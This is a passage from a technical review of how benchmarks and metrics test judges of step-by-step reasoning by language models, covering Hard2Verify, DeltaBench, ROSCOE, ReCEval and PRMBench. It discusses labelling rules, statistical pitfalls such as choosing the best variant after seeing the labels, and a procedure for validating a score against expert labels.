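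The labels took more than 500 hours of work. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The annotators had the official solutions and could use software and language models. Three rounds of review followed the first labelling. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average, and reviewing it took another 63.

A step passed only if it was correct and sufficiently justified. If it used a theorem, the annotators checked that the theorem's conditions held. If a model wrote that a second case "follows similarly", they checked that it did. If a proof omitted a case, they marked its last step wrong, because no step contained the omission.

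They marked 780 steps wrong, and the published rates imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions had no wrong step. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but produced only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72.

### How the strict rule changes a score

As described earlier, Hard2Verify counts every step that depends on a mistake as wrong, even if the step itself is valid.

The benchmark has three tasks: labeling every step, deciding whether the whole solution is correct, and naming the first error. The main score for all three is what Pandit and colleagues call balanced F1, which has the same formula as ProcessBench's F1.

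Suppose a solution has nine steps, the error is in step 5, and steps 6 to 9 follow validly from it. Three judges could score as follows:

| Steps the judge rejects | Names the first error | F1 on steps, strict rule | F1 on steps, carried-forward errors excused |
|---|---|---|---|
| only 5 | yes | 33 | 100 |
| 6 to 9 | no | 89 | 0 |
| 5 to 9 | yes | 100 | 67 |

The strict rule scores the judge that flags only the error far below the judge that detects the problem one step late, while first-error scoring ranks them in the opposite order.

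The effect is as large on the real data. A judge that rejected only the first wrong step in each of the 158 flawed solutions would score 100 on identifying first errors. But it would catch only 158 of the 780 wrong steps, or 20%, so its F1 on steps would be 34. A language model can avoid this low score because its prompt explains the labeling rule. A process reward model (PRM) gets no such instruction, so its step score depends partly on whether its training labels followed the same rule.

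### How closed and open judges scored

The table shows balanced F1 for seven of the 29 judges.

| Judge | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B (open) | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (open) | 64.0 | 77.9 | 50.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (open PRM) | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
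| Llama-3.3-70B (open) | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

The two best judges were closed models, though gpt-oss-120B roughly matched OpenAI's o3. The last two judges, the PRM and Llama, did much better on ProcessBench, where they scored 78.3 and 58.0. The strict rule cannot explain their low scores here, since they also failed to identify the first error.

Weak judges failed mostly by accepting wrong steps. Llama accepted 98% of the correct steps but caught only 10% of the wrong ones. In one case, a step written by Gemini 2.5 Pro treated two polynomials as identical after showing only that they agreed at a single point. Another open judge, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

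Small differences in the table mean little. GPT-5 recognised 33 of the 42 sound solutions in the first-error task, so its rate has a margin of sampling error of about 12 points. The PRM results are even less certain. Pandit and colleagues chose the PRMs' thresholds using 100 of the solutions, and the rates for the 72B model are consistent with a sample of 100 solutions, of which only 18 were sound.

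The prompt also affects scores. When Pandit and colleagues asked for a verdict on every step and took the first rejected step as the judge's answer, Gemini's first-error score rose from 52.5 to 62.8 and GPT-5's from 69.7 to 75.7, but Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 45.2 to 33.6. Longer thinking raised gpt-oss-20B's step score from 59.7 to 70.9, while a majority vote over as many as 16 short checks barely changed that score. Voting had helped QwQ-32B-Preview a lot on ProcessBench, so it is worth testing before adopting.

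Pandit and colleagues also compared how often the three generators wrote a correct step with how often they judged their own steps correctly. The second rate was usually higher, and they conclude that verifying tends to be easier than solving. The comparison supports this less than it seems to, because the two rates would be equal for a judge that approved every step. A higher second rate shows only that the judge rejects more incorrect steps than correct ones.

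*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses Hard2Verify to test a method that rewrites a proof as separate modules and checks each one. The paper reports ordinary precision and recall on wrong steps, so its figures are not directly comparable with the balanced F1 scores above.

### Proofs with grades

Other tests compare a judge's grade for a whole proof with an expert's. Unlike a right/wrong label, a grade shows how much a flaw matters, but it doesn't show where the flaw is.

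In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) built Trojan-Bench from the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They took correct solutions and marking schemes from MathArena, a project that tests language models on new competition problems, and inserted errors meant to lower the score by a chosen number of points. An error in a fundamental part of the proof lowered the score more, because the points that depended on that part were lost as well. Two experts then graded each of the 48 proofs from 0 to 7.

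The experts gave the same grade to 58% of the proofs and came within one point on 85%. Their quadratic weighted kappa was 0.76. This measure of agreement corrects for chance and penalises a two-point difference four times as heavily as a one-point difference. None of the 20 language models tested agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other. The comparison between similar models is uncertain because there were only 48 proofs, and the doubt about PRMBench's inserted errors applies here too.

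Human grading is still the standard for important results. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduces IMO-ProofBench and an automatic grader that gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and grading guidelines. The paper calls this grader a reasonable proxy for experts but bases all its main results on human grades.

Tests on research-level mathematics are very small. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used 21 proofs, 10 of them invalid. A judge that read each proof as a whole caught 8 of the 10, and one that checked each step against its stated premises caught all 10. This difference of two proofs is weak evidence for checking steps separately, though the approach is sensible. The 95% confidence interval for 8 out of 10 runs from about 44% to 97%.

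A model's skill at writing proofs also does not always predict its skill at checking them. On Hard2Verify, models that were better at solving problems tended to be better judges, but *AdvancedMathBench* found that the two abilities followed different patterns across models.

### Long traces: DeltaBench

The solutions in Hard2Verify are finished write-ups with about nine steps each. DeltaBench (He, Li and colleagues, *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, February 2025) tests judges on the longer text a model writes while exploring a problem. It contains 1,236 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, with an average length of 4,418 tokens. The problems cover mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning.

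Labelling every line of such a trace would be slow, and many lines do too little to be judged alone. He and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 group the lines into sections, an average of 16 per trace, each covering a separate sub-task. Annotators recorded whether each section changed strategy, helped to reach the answer, contained an error, or reflected on earlier work. If a section contained an error, they also noted the first wrong step and a correction.

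A judge had to find all the wrong sections. These early results are now mainly of historical interest:

| Judge | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 57.2 | 37.4 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.9 | 35.4 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 30.3 | 35.0 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 32.7 | 28.4 |
| o1-mini | 22.9 | 22.9 | 19.9 |

o1-mini scored much lower here than its 87.9 on ProcessBench. Part of the drop comes from the stricter task, but o1-mini also fell behind models it had easily beaten on ProcessBench. A high score on short solutions is therefore poor evidence that a judge can handle long traces. The score of 0.71 reported earlier for ARES on DeltaBench uses a different F1, so it is not comparable with the scores in this table.

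He and colleagues did not trust PRM thresholds set on short solutions, so they rejected any section that scored more than one standard deviation below the average. This rule needs no labels, but the number of rejections depends on the spread of the scores instead of the number of errors. Ranking the sections avoids this problem. The section that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored lowest in a trace was wrong 49% of the time, which could help a person decide where to start reading.

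Critic models did worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on those of 1,000 to 3,000. PRMs' scores varied less with length but were lower overall. Length may not be the only cause, since harder problems probably produce longer traces.

### Why a retracted step is hard to label

Long traces often contain a false step that the model later withdraws. Suppose a model solves the pen problem like this:

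1. 12 × 8 = 96.
2. 96 − 15 = 71.
3. 71 × 2 = 142.
4. Wait, 96 − 15 is 81.
5. 81 × 2 = 162.

Step 2 is false, but the final answer doesn't depend on it. It should count as an error if the label describes the statement itself, but not if the label describes the statement's effect on the answer.

*Beyond the First Error* (2025) proposes two rules for labelling such traces. Under error propagation, a step is wrong if it builds on a mistake. Under error cessation, a step is correct if it corrects the mistake or starts a new approach without errors. AudioProcessBench, a benchmark of reasoning about sound, instead counts a false claim as an error only if the derivation of the final answer relies on it or the answer repeats it.

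| Step | First error only | Propagation and cessation | Only errors the answer relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | correct | correct |
| 2 | first error | wrong | correct |
| 3 | no label | wrong | debatable |
| 4 | no label | correct | correct |
| 5 | no label | correct | correct |

Step 3 is debatable under the last rule because it uses the false 71, but the answer of 162 does not depend on step 3. Hard2Verify's strict rule should give the same labels as the middle column, since step 4 goes back to the correct 96.

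A judge that scores step 2 as the model writes it also has no access to the later repair in step 4. A PRM trained on the labels in the last column would therefore have to predict whether the model will correct its mistake. Labels from sampled continuations create a similar problem, which is why Xie and colleagues looked for explicit corrections in the continuations.

The wording can also be unclear. An annotator may not want to treat a guess such as "Maybe 71 are left?" as a false claim. A model that writes "wait" may not go on to fix an error, and may even withdraw a correct step. He et al. found that about 68% of the reflections in their traces did not lead to the right answer.

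The safest solution is to record two labels, one for whether the step was false when the model wrote it and one for whether the answer depends on it. Someone training a model to avoid mistakes can use the first, and someone deciding whether to trust the answer can use the second.

### Science with images and reasoning about sound

The same method works outside text-based mathematics, but the judge must then check the model's interpretation of visual or audio input as well as its inferences.

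*ProJudge* (Ai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 400 problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, some with images. Five models, drawn from a pool of ten, solved each problem. Six annotators labelled the steps and gave each wrong one an error type, such as a misread image, a calculation error or missing knowledge. Reasoning errors were the most common, followed by misread images and miscalculations. Knowledge errors were more common in biology and chemistry.

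The benchmark has 2,400 solutions and 50,118 step labels. One solution in six is a reference solution, and Ai and colleagues labelled all of its steps as correct. A judge that recognised the style of a reference solution could approve it without checking its steps, so a judge's accuracy on the model-written solutions is worth calculating separately.

AudioProcessBench, from June 2026, contains 3,872 chains in which six models answered questions about audio clips. A model might claim to hear a dog that isn't there and then reason validly from the bark. To label the 23,497 steps, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, first had Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus judge every step. How far the two models agreed determined what people did next:

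- If they agreed on every step and error type, the labels stood, and people checked only a random sample of 200 chains.
- If they disagreed slightly, two people labelled the chain, and a third settled any dispute. Zhao and colleagues discarded the chain if all three differed.
- If they disagreed strongly, the same procedure applied, but only after an inspection that removed chains with poor reasoning, badly divided steps or unreliable model labels.

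This reserves human review for doubtful cases, but mistakes that both models make can pass without it. Choosing models from different families makes shared mistakes less likely but cannot rule them out. The check on the 200 chains offers limited reassurance, because the reported figure of over 95% measures how often the two people agreed with each other on where the errors were, not how often they agreed with the models.

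The procedure also removes some of the hardest cases, so the benchmark is probably easier than the chains it came from. Finally, it may favour judges that resemble the two annotators, one of which was a Gemini model. Gemini-3-Flash had the highest overall score, 67.9, compared with 63.2 for the best open model, Step-Audio-R1. It may well be the best judge, but comparing judges only on the chains that people labelled would show how much of its lead remains.

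### Choosing a test that matches the chains

A user should first read a sample of the chains to be judged and note who wrote them, how long they are, whether they end in a short answer, and how often the model changes its approach.

| Test | What the judge reads | Average length | What it must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify | contest solutions by strong models of 2025 | 9 steps | a label for every step |
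| Trojan-Bench | contest proofs with inserted errors | not divided into steps | a grade from 0 to 7 |
| DeltaBench | exploratory traces by early reasoning models | 16 sections | a label for every section |
| ProJudge | science solutions, some with images | 21 steps | a label and error type for every step |
| AudioProcessBench | reasoning about audio clips | 6 steps | a label for every step |

Hard2Verify is the closest match for finished proofs. DeltaBench is closer in style to raw reasoning traces, although its traces come from much older models. Neither benchmark covers long traces by current models on olympiad problems, so anyone testing a judge on such traces will have to label some.

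The test's difficulty should also suit the judges being compared. It is too easy to choose between them if they all score in the high 80s, and too hard if most approve nearly every step. ProcessBench is still more useful for comparing small judges on school mathematics, because Hard2Verify would mostly show that they all fail on olympiad proofs.

The test should also include solutions by the model that the judge will check, especially if that model is also the judge. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own DeltaBench traces than on those of other models, and the two best open judges on AudioProcessBench also did worse on their own chains. On Hard2Verify, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the smallest share of errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also caught the smallest share in Gemini's solutions, so those errors may have been harder to find.

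The problems in Hard2Verify are now more than a year old, and its solutions and labels are public, so a newer judge may have been trained on them. Testing such a judge on 20 or 30 solutions to problems from this year's contests, labelled under the same rule, would show whether its score on the published set still holds.

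## Checking a score against expert judgement

When researchers insert an error into a reasoning chain, they know where it is and can count how often a score finds it. The locations of mistakes that models make on their own are not known in advance, so experts have to label the chains first. Researchers have compared ROSCOE and ReCEval with the same set of expert labels, and agreement with the labels was only modest for both.

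### ROSCOE's human study

Golovneva and colleagues had five experts label chains from five datasets. The chains for GSM8K came from an existing collection of model-written solutions, and GPT-3 wrote the rest. Anonymous crowd workers had struggled to label chains accurately, even when paid more than $30 an hour on average. The experts took about two and a half minutes per chain.

For each step, the experts answered yes/no questions about eight of ROSCOE's nine error types. For coherency, they judged whether the step had faulty logic, meaning a conclusion that contradicted earlier text or lacked support. For the whole chain, they noted whether a necessary step was missing. They also rated from 1 to 5 how well the chain answered the question and how much sense it made.

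Most of the labels describe single steps, but the comparison was between whole chains. A chain counted as having an error if the error appeared anywhere in it, and Somers' D measured whether such chains scored lower than the others. A high D therefore doesn't show that a metric can find the faulty step.

ROSCOE's two embedding-based families reached a D of 0.62 to 1.00 on perturbed chains with the fine-tuned embedding, and 0.34 to 0.82 on the expert labels. For GSM8K, the alignment family ranged from 0.39 to 0.50 across all three embeddings, and the similarity family from 0.47 to 0.64. The contradiction checks reached 0.35.

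These figures are still generous, because each is the highest D that any metric in the family achieved on any type of error. The next table shows what the best results on four of the datasets were based on, and how closely ROSCOE's best metric correlated with the experts' ratings of overall quality.

| Dataset | Chains | Best D for any error | Chains with that error | Best D for overall quality |
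|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (counting and comparing facts in a paragraph) | 210 | 0.82, redundancy | 25 | 0.22 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 200 | 0.64, redundancy | 13 | 0.32 |
| ESNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 151 | 0.80, hallucination | 4 | 0.30 |
| CosmosQA (commonsense questions about everyday stories) | 195 | 0.66, redundancy | 15 | 0.18 |

On SemEval, the fifth dataset, the best D for any error was 0.54.

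The results for overall quality are much lower. A D of 0.32 means that when the experts rated two GSM8K chains differently, the metric scored the better one higher about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On CosmosQA, it did so 59% of the time.

The labels also cast doubt on ROSCOE's fine-tuned embedding. Training on damaged chains had made several metrics much better at finding the same kinds of damage. But on the expert labels, the alignment family's best result was higher with the general embedding, all-mpnet-base-v2, than with the fine-tuned one on all five datasets, including GSM8K (0.50 against 0.39). Some of these maximum values depend on very few chains, but the consistent pattern suggests that the training improved detection of the inserted damage more than detection of the mistakes models make themselves.

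### When a metric responds in opposite directions

A metric can track two types of error and still be a poor measure of overall quality. On DROP, Faithfulness-Step, which measures how closely the steps resemble the problem, had a D of 0.50 for factual errors. Its D for redundancy was −0.57, meaning that chains with unnecessary information usually scored higher than chains without it. This makes sense because the unnecessary information often comes from the problem's paragraph. The two effects work against each other, and the metric's D for overall quality was only 0.10.

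Some of the positive results are also hard to explain by what the metric measures. Repetition-Step, computed with the original SimCSE embedding, had ROSCOE's highest D on GSM8K for redundancy, but also for overall quality, missing steps, mistakes about general knowledge and miscalculations, even though its formula doesn't check calculations.

Chain length may be part of the explanation, since longer chains give Repetition-Step more pairs of steps to compare and tend to come from harder problems, on which models make more mistakes. Chain length could also explain why Perplexity-Chain had a D of −0.33 for quality on GSM8K, which means that chains with more predictable text tended to be worse. In a longer chain, the language model has more earlier text to help it predict each word.

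A simple way to test this is to use the number of steps as a score and calculate its D on the same labels. If step count does as well as the metric, the comparison doesn't show that the metric detects anything beyond step count.

### ReCEval on the same labels

Prasad and colleagues tested ReCEval on the chains from GSM8K and DROP. On GSM8K, its best metric had a D of 0.36 for overall quality, compared with 0.28 for the best ROSCOE metric they tested. This means that ReCEval scored the better-rated chain higher in about 68% of pairs, and ROSCOE in about 64%.

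The comparison left out some of ROSCOE's stronger results because it used only the fine-tuned embedding for the embedding-based metrics. The table adds the best results that Golovneva and colleagues reported for the same GSM8K chains with any embedding.

| Expert judgement | ReCEval's best | ROSCOE's best in the ReCEval paper | ROSCOE's best in its own paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
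| Coherence | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Faulty logic | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| General knowledge | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Hallucination | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Redundancy | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Arithmetic | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

With the other embeddings included, ReCEval's lead on quality shrinks by half, and ROSCOE is ahead in the last four rows. However, the final column takes the best of more variants, which favours ROSCOE. The rows for hallucination and arithmetic are especially uncertain because only eight chains had hallucinations and only seven had arithmetic errors.

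For quality judgements on DROP, the ReCEval paper's table reports a D of 0.22 for ReCEval and 0.20 for ROSCOE, though the paper's text gives 0.19 for ROSCOE. ROSCOE's Grammar metric, which the comparison didn't include, also reached 0.22. Fewer than 20% of DROP's chains have more than one step, so it is a weak test of either method's checks between steps.

Neither lead is large enough to show which method agrees better with experts. With 200 chains, the D of an uninformative score would vary by chance with a standard deviation of roughly 0.06 to 0.08, depending on how the ratings were spread. Prasad and colleagues mark which correlations differ significantly from zero, but do not report whether ReCEval's differ significantly from ROSCOE's.

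For quality on GSM8K, all four ReCEval variants scored higher than the 0.28 reported for ROSCOE in the same paper. The strict entailment check scored 0.36, the looser version 0.34, the contradiction check 0.32 and information gain 0.30. ReCEval's lead there therefore doesn't depend on which variant is chosen.

### Choosing the best variant after seeing the labels

Both papers calculate D for several variants and report the highest, using the same labels to choose the variant and to measure it. A user with new chains has no labels, so can't choose this way. The reported figure is also likely to be too high, because the variant with the highest D often got there partly by chance.

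Suppose 18 scores are completely random and independent of one another. Someone tests them on 40 flawed and 160 sound chains. If f is the number of flawed chains, s the number of sound ones and n the total, the standard deviation of D for a random score without ties is:

√((n + 1) / (3 × f × s)) = √(201 / (3 × 40 × 160)) ≈ 0.10

The true D of every score is 0, but the highest of 18 measured values will average about 0.19, or 1.8 standard deviations above 0. Reported alone, 0.19 could look like weak agreement with the experts, but the same score would average 0 on new chains.

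This illustration doesn't estimate how much either paper's results are inflated. The metrics in those papers are related to one another, so chance can inflate their maximum less than it could with 18 independent scores, and some of the metrics are clearly informative. Golovneva and colleagues also took the maximum across error types, which can increase the inflation from chance.

The problem is worse for rare errors. Hallucination on GSM8K has only 8 flawed chains and 192 sound ones, so the standard deviation is 0.21, and the best of 18 random scores would average about 0.38. ROSCOE's 0.50 is higher, but it is much weaker evidence than a D of 0.50 based on 80 flawed chains would be.

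Golovneva and colleagues left out correlations that were not statistically significant. This removes some flukes, such as a D of 0.98 for repetition on GSM8K, where only two chains contained a repetition. But four metrics and nine error types give 36 tests, and about two would pass at the 5% significance level even if none of the metrics carried any information.

ROSCOE's own results show that a metric chosen on one dataset can perform differently on others. Repetition-Step with the original SimCSE embedding was its best metric for overall quality on GSM8K. The table shows how that metric performed on two other datasets.

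| Dataset | D for overall quality | D for missing steps |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| DROP | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| ESNLI | −0.02 | −0.50 |

Someone who chose this metric for its results on GSM8K and then used it to find missing steps in ESNLI chains would have ranked the incomplete chain above the complete one in about three-quarters of pairs. One likely reason is that a chain with fewer steps has less to repeat. Some change is expected because the three datasets involve different kinds of reasoning, but the drop is a good reason to test variants on the kind of chain they will judge before choosing one.

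### Cut-offs that don't carry over

Even if a metric ranks chains well in two datasets, one cut-off may not work for both. In ROSCOE's tests, Info-Chain separated chains with a repeated step from intact ones within each dataset. A cut-off of around 0.95 suited EntailmentBank, but it would have flagged almost every chain in EQASC, including the intact ones. Golovneva and colleagues found similar shifts between datasets in the scores of the general text metrics they used as baselines.

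Somers' D does not show whether a cut-off that works on one dataset will work on another, because it depends only on the order of the scores within each dataset. Suppose the sound chains in dataset A score 0.96 to 0.99 and the flawed ones 0.85 to 0.94, while in dataset B the sound chains score 0.75 to 0.84 and the flawed ones 0.60 to 0.70. D is 1 in both datasets, but a cut-off of 0.95 classifies every chain in A correctly and marks every chain in B as flawed.

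Subtracting each dataset's average score would not always fix this, since Golovneva and colleagues found that the spread of the scores changes too. It is safer to set the cut-off on labelled chains like those the metric will judge. Without labels, a person can still use the scores to decide which chains to read first, starting with the lowest.

Drift also affects correlations calculated across combined datasets. If A and B are the same size and half the chains in each are flawed, combining them lowers D from 1 to 0.5, because A's flawed chains score higher than B's sound ones.

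Combining datasets can make a useless metric look good. Suppose datasets A and B are the same size, and 10% of the chains in A are flawed and 50% of those in B. A metric scores every chain in A higher than any in B, but its scores within each dataset are random, so they don't separate sound chains from flawed ones. On the combined chains, its Somers' D is still about 0.48. Mixing easy and hard problems can have the same effect, so D should be calculated within each group and then averaged.

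### How model judges compare with people

Language models used as judges need the same check. GPT-4o-mini's ratings for the Filtered Reasoning Score were within one point of human ratings 78% of the time. Pathak and colleagues also compared its ratings with those of two stronger models, and found they were within one point of GPT-4o's 82% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 75% of the time. GPT-4o-mini therefore agreed with people about as often as it did with the stronger models.

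How impressive 78% is depends on how often the judges use each rating. Two judges who picked ratings from 1 to 5 at random, each equally often, would be within one point of each other 52% of the time. If they still picked at random but gave a 5 to 60% of chains, a 4 to 20%, a 3 to 10%, and a 2 or a 1 to 5% each, they would be within one point of each other 71% of the time.

The rank correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings is therefore better evidence that the judge recognises good chains. But the judge had the correct answers, so it could reach a fairly high correlation just by rating chains with the right answer high and the rest low, if people did the same. Calculating the correlation only among chains with correct answers would show how well the judge assesses the reasoning itself.

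The ratings also cover whole chains, so they don't show whether the judge would agree with people about single steps. Agreement on single steps is usually harder to reach, as it was for the annotators in the physics pilot.

### What agreement among experts allows

A score can't agree perfectly with experts who disagree with one another, so the natural comparison is with how well a second expert agrees with the first. This comparison only works if both results use the same measure of agreement.

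Suppose two experts label 200 chains, and each marks 40 as flawed. They both flag 28 of the same chains, each flags 12 that the other accepts, and both accept the remaining 148. There are several ways to describe their agreement:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | (28 + 148) / 200 | 0.88 |
| F1 on flawed chains | 28 / 40 | 0.70 |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) | 0.63 |
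| Somers' D | 28/40 − 12/160 | 0.63 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Two experts who each flagged 20% of the chains at random would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of them. F1 and D treat one expert's labels as the truth and the other's as predictions.

A metric with a D of 0.36 on these chains should be compared with the second expert's 0.63, not with 1 and certainly not with 0.88. We can't make this comparison for ROSCOE's study because the description of the annotation includes no figure for agreement among the five experts. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap between 0.36 and 1 is due to the metrics and how much to the labels.

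*TRACE*, the study of argument structure, compares its classifier with experts using two different scales. Kim and Yang had three senior researchers in language processing label 400 sentences by their role in the argument. The researchers' kappa was 0.672, and the classifier's average F1 against their labels was 0.666. Kim and Yang conclude that the classifier is close to the limit set by human agreement, but the similarity between the two numbers means little because only kappa corrects for chance. A fair comparison would use each researcher's F1 against the others, or the classifier's kappa.

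Among the individual labels, the classifier did best on qualifiers, with an F1 of 0.82, because words such as "probably" make them easy to recognise. It did worst on warrants, with 0.55, because the link between evidence and a claim is often unstated. The labels describe a sentence's role, so these scores don't measure how well people agree on whether a step is right.

A judge can agree with an expert more often than a second expert does, so agreement between two experts is not a strict upper limit. If each expert is right about 90% of the chains and their mistakes are independent, they agree with each other on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the chains. A perfect judge would agree with each of them on 90%.

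High agreement between experts can hide wrong labels if the experts make the same mistakes. If two experts both accept a fluent but false step, a judge that finds the error will get a lower score.

Annotators sometimes disagree about the question they are asked rather than about the chain. Lee and Hockenmaier, for example, describe disagreements over what a writer may leave out. Adding annotators would make the average more stable but would not remove the disagreement. It helps more to specify who the reader is and what that reader already knows, because a pupil may need a step that a mathematician can skip.

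### Checking the labels

Labels in a published benchmark can be wrong, which lowers even a perfect judge's score. If each chain is labelled correct or incorrect and 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge will score only 95%. This matters little when comparing judges that score 60% and 75%, but a lot when they score 93% and 95%.

The easiest way to look for wrong labels is to recheck the chains where a strong judge disagrees with the label. This finds many mistakes quickly, but it can only raise the judge's score, because nobody rechecks the chains where the judge and the label agree but are both wrong.

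Suppose a judge matches the labels on 850 of 1,000 chains. Experts re-examine the other 150 and find the judge was right on 45. Its accuracy seems to rise from 85% to 89.5%. If the experts also examined the 850 agreements, they might find 34 where both the judge and the label were wrong. The judge's true accuracy would then be (850 − 34 + 45) / 1,000, or 86.1%.

A fair audit therefore also includes a random sample of the agreements. The experts should not know the original label or the judge's verdict, since either could influence them. They also need the original rules. An annotator who excuses carried-forward errors would mark hundreds of Hard2Verify's labels as wrong, even though they are correct under its strict rule.

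### A procedure for validating a score

The following procedure avoids most of these problems.

1. **Sample the chains.** Take them at random from the ones the score will judge, with the same model, subject and length. If flawed chains are rare, include extra chains that look suspicious, but record how likely each chain was to be selected so that the results can be weighted.
2. **Write the labelling rules.** Define a step, the property to judge, and the treatment of carried-forward errors and retracted steps. Try the rules on about 20 chains and revise them where the experts read them differently.
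3. **Label every chain twice.** Two experts work separately, without seeing the score. Calculate their agreement before they discuss anything, then have a third expert settle the differences.
4. **Divide the chains into two halves.** Keep all chains for the same problem in the same half. Otherwise a variant that happens to suit a particular problem gets credit for it twice.
5. **Choose on the first half.** Compare the variants, embeddings, prompts and thresholds there, as many as desired.
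6. **Report on the second half.** Run only the chosen version, with its threshold unchanged. Give D, the share of flawed chains caught and the share of sound chains wrongly flagged, each with a confidence interval.
7. **Compare with simple baselines.** Chain length is one. If an answer key exists, another is whether the final answer is correct.

To calculate the intervals, a program can draw problems at random from the second half, allowing repeats, until it has as many as that half contains. It then recalculates the result on this sample, repeats the whole process a few thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. It should draw whole problems even when the score applies to single steps, because steps in the same chain often share an error. Two hundred chains of ten steps therefore give much less information than 2,000 unrelated steps.

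Suppose a team labels 400 chains, finds 80 flawed, and splits them into two halves, each with 40 flawed and 160 sound chains. The team's best variant of the score has a D of 0.48 on the first half and 0.39 on the second. The team should report 0.39, with an interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.6. The score is clearly better than chance, but if the two experts had a D of 0.63 against each other, it is probably not as good as a second expert.

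With half as many chains, the second half would contain only 20 flawed ones. If the score caught 14 (70%), the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points. Someone who can't get more labels can divide the chains into five parts, choose the variant on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. This uses all the labels for testing, but it evaluates the method of choosing a variant rather than any single variant, since the choice may differ between rounds.

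Labelling time depends mostly on the difficulty of the chains. ROSCOE's experts needed two and a half minutes per chain, so labelling 200 chains twice would take about 17 hours at that rate. Grading a solution for Hard2Verify took 90 minutes, which would bring the total to 600 hours. For difficult proofs, it may be better to label fewer chains, test only one or two variants and accept a wide interval.

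The result applies only to chains like those in the sample. If a new model writes the chains or the problems get harder, a fresh sample of 30 or 40 labelled chains can reveal a large change in the share that the threshold flags. After such a change, the team needs a new threshold and enough new labels to test it.

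## Checking whether a step score selects better answers

Labelling chains takes a lot of expert time, so developers often test a step score by best-of-N selection, which needs only an answer key. They measure how often the highest-scoring of N solutions has the right answer. This test could replace much of the labelling if judges that are better at finding faulty steps also chose right answers more often, but the evidence for that link is weak.

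### PRMBench scores and selection

Song and colleagues had QwQ-32B-Preview write eight solutions to each problem in MATH and OlympiadBench. Seven process reward models (PRMs) each scored every step, and a solution's score was the product of its step scores. The table compares the accuracy of the answers chosen using these solution scores with PRMScore, PRMBench's overall measure of how well a judge labels steps.

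| PRM | PRMScore | Accuracy of chosen answers |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 65.1 | 75.1% |
| Math-Shepherd | 47.0 | 74.3% |
| MATHMinos-7B | 54.2 | 73.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.5 | 73.4% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 54.2 | 73.0% |
| Llemma-PRM800k-7B | 52.0 | 72.8% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 60.1 | 72.7% |

Math-Shepherd had the lowest PRMScore but was second best at choosing answers. Somers' D between the two measures was −0.05, and Song and colleagues conclude that step-level and answer-level tests give inconsistent results.

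Seven PRMs are too few to support that conclusion. They form 21 pairs, and a D of −0.05 means that 10 pairs had the same order on both tests and 11 had opposite orders. If one of those 11 had the same order instead, D would be positive. If the two tests were unrelated, D would have a standard deviation of about 0.32, and it would need to be at least 0.71 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. The result is compatible with no link or with a moderate link in either direction.

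The PRMs' accuracies at choosing answers were also too close to rank the PRMs reliably, with a standard deviation of 0.81 points, compared with 6.40 for PRMScore. Part of the spread in PRMScore comes from the PRMs' thresholds for rejecting a step. Selection uses no threshold, so a PRM that scores every step too low can still choose good answers.

The fuller results in the appendix to the PRMBench paper suggest the opposite. For 13 PRMs and four test sets, D was 0.28, although this is also within the range expected by chance. For 13 language models prompted as judges, it was −0.15.

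The majority vote among the eight answers may be a poor baseline for the seven PRMs, which all seem to do far better than its 56.1% accuracy. MetaMath-7B, a prompted judge that caught only 9% of the flawed steps in PRMBench, chose the right answer 80.9% of the time on the four test sets, compared with 72.9% for the vote. Such a weak judge is unlikely to have gained 8 points by reading the steps. A random pick may already have beaten the vote, for example if the program treated 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers and split the majority. Song and colleagues don't report the accuracy of a random pick, so it is unclear how much any of the judges helped.

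### Why selection can favour a lenient judge

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) explains how a PRM can choose answers well while missing errors. Language models often reach the right answer through a faulty step, and a selection test gives the PRM full credit for choosing such a solution.

Suppose a model writes three solutions to the pen problem, whose answer is 162. A strict judge gives each correct step 0.95 and each wrong step 0.10, then multiplies the scores.

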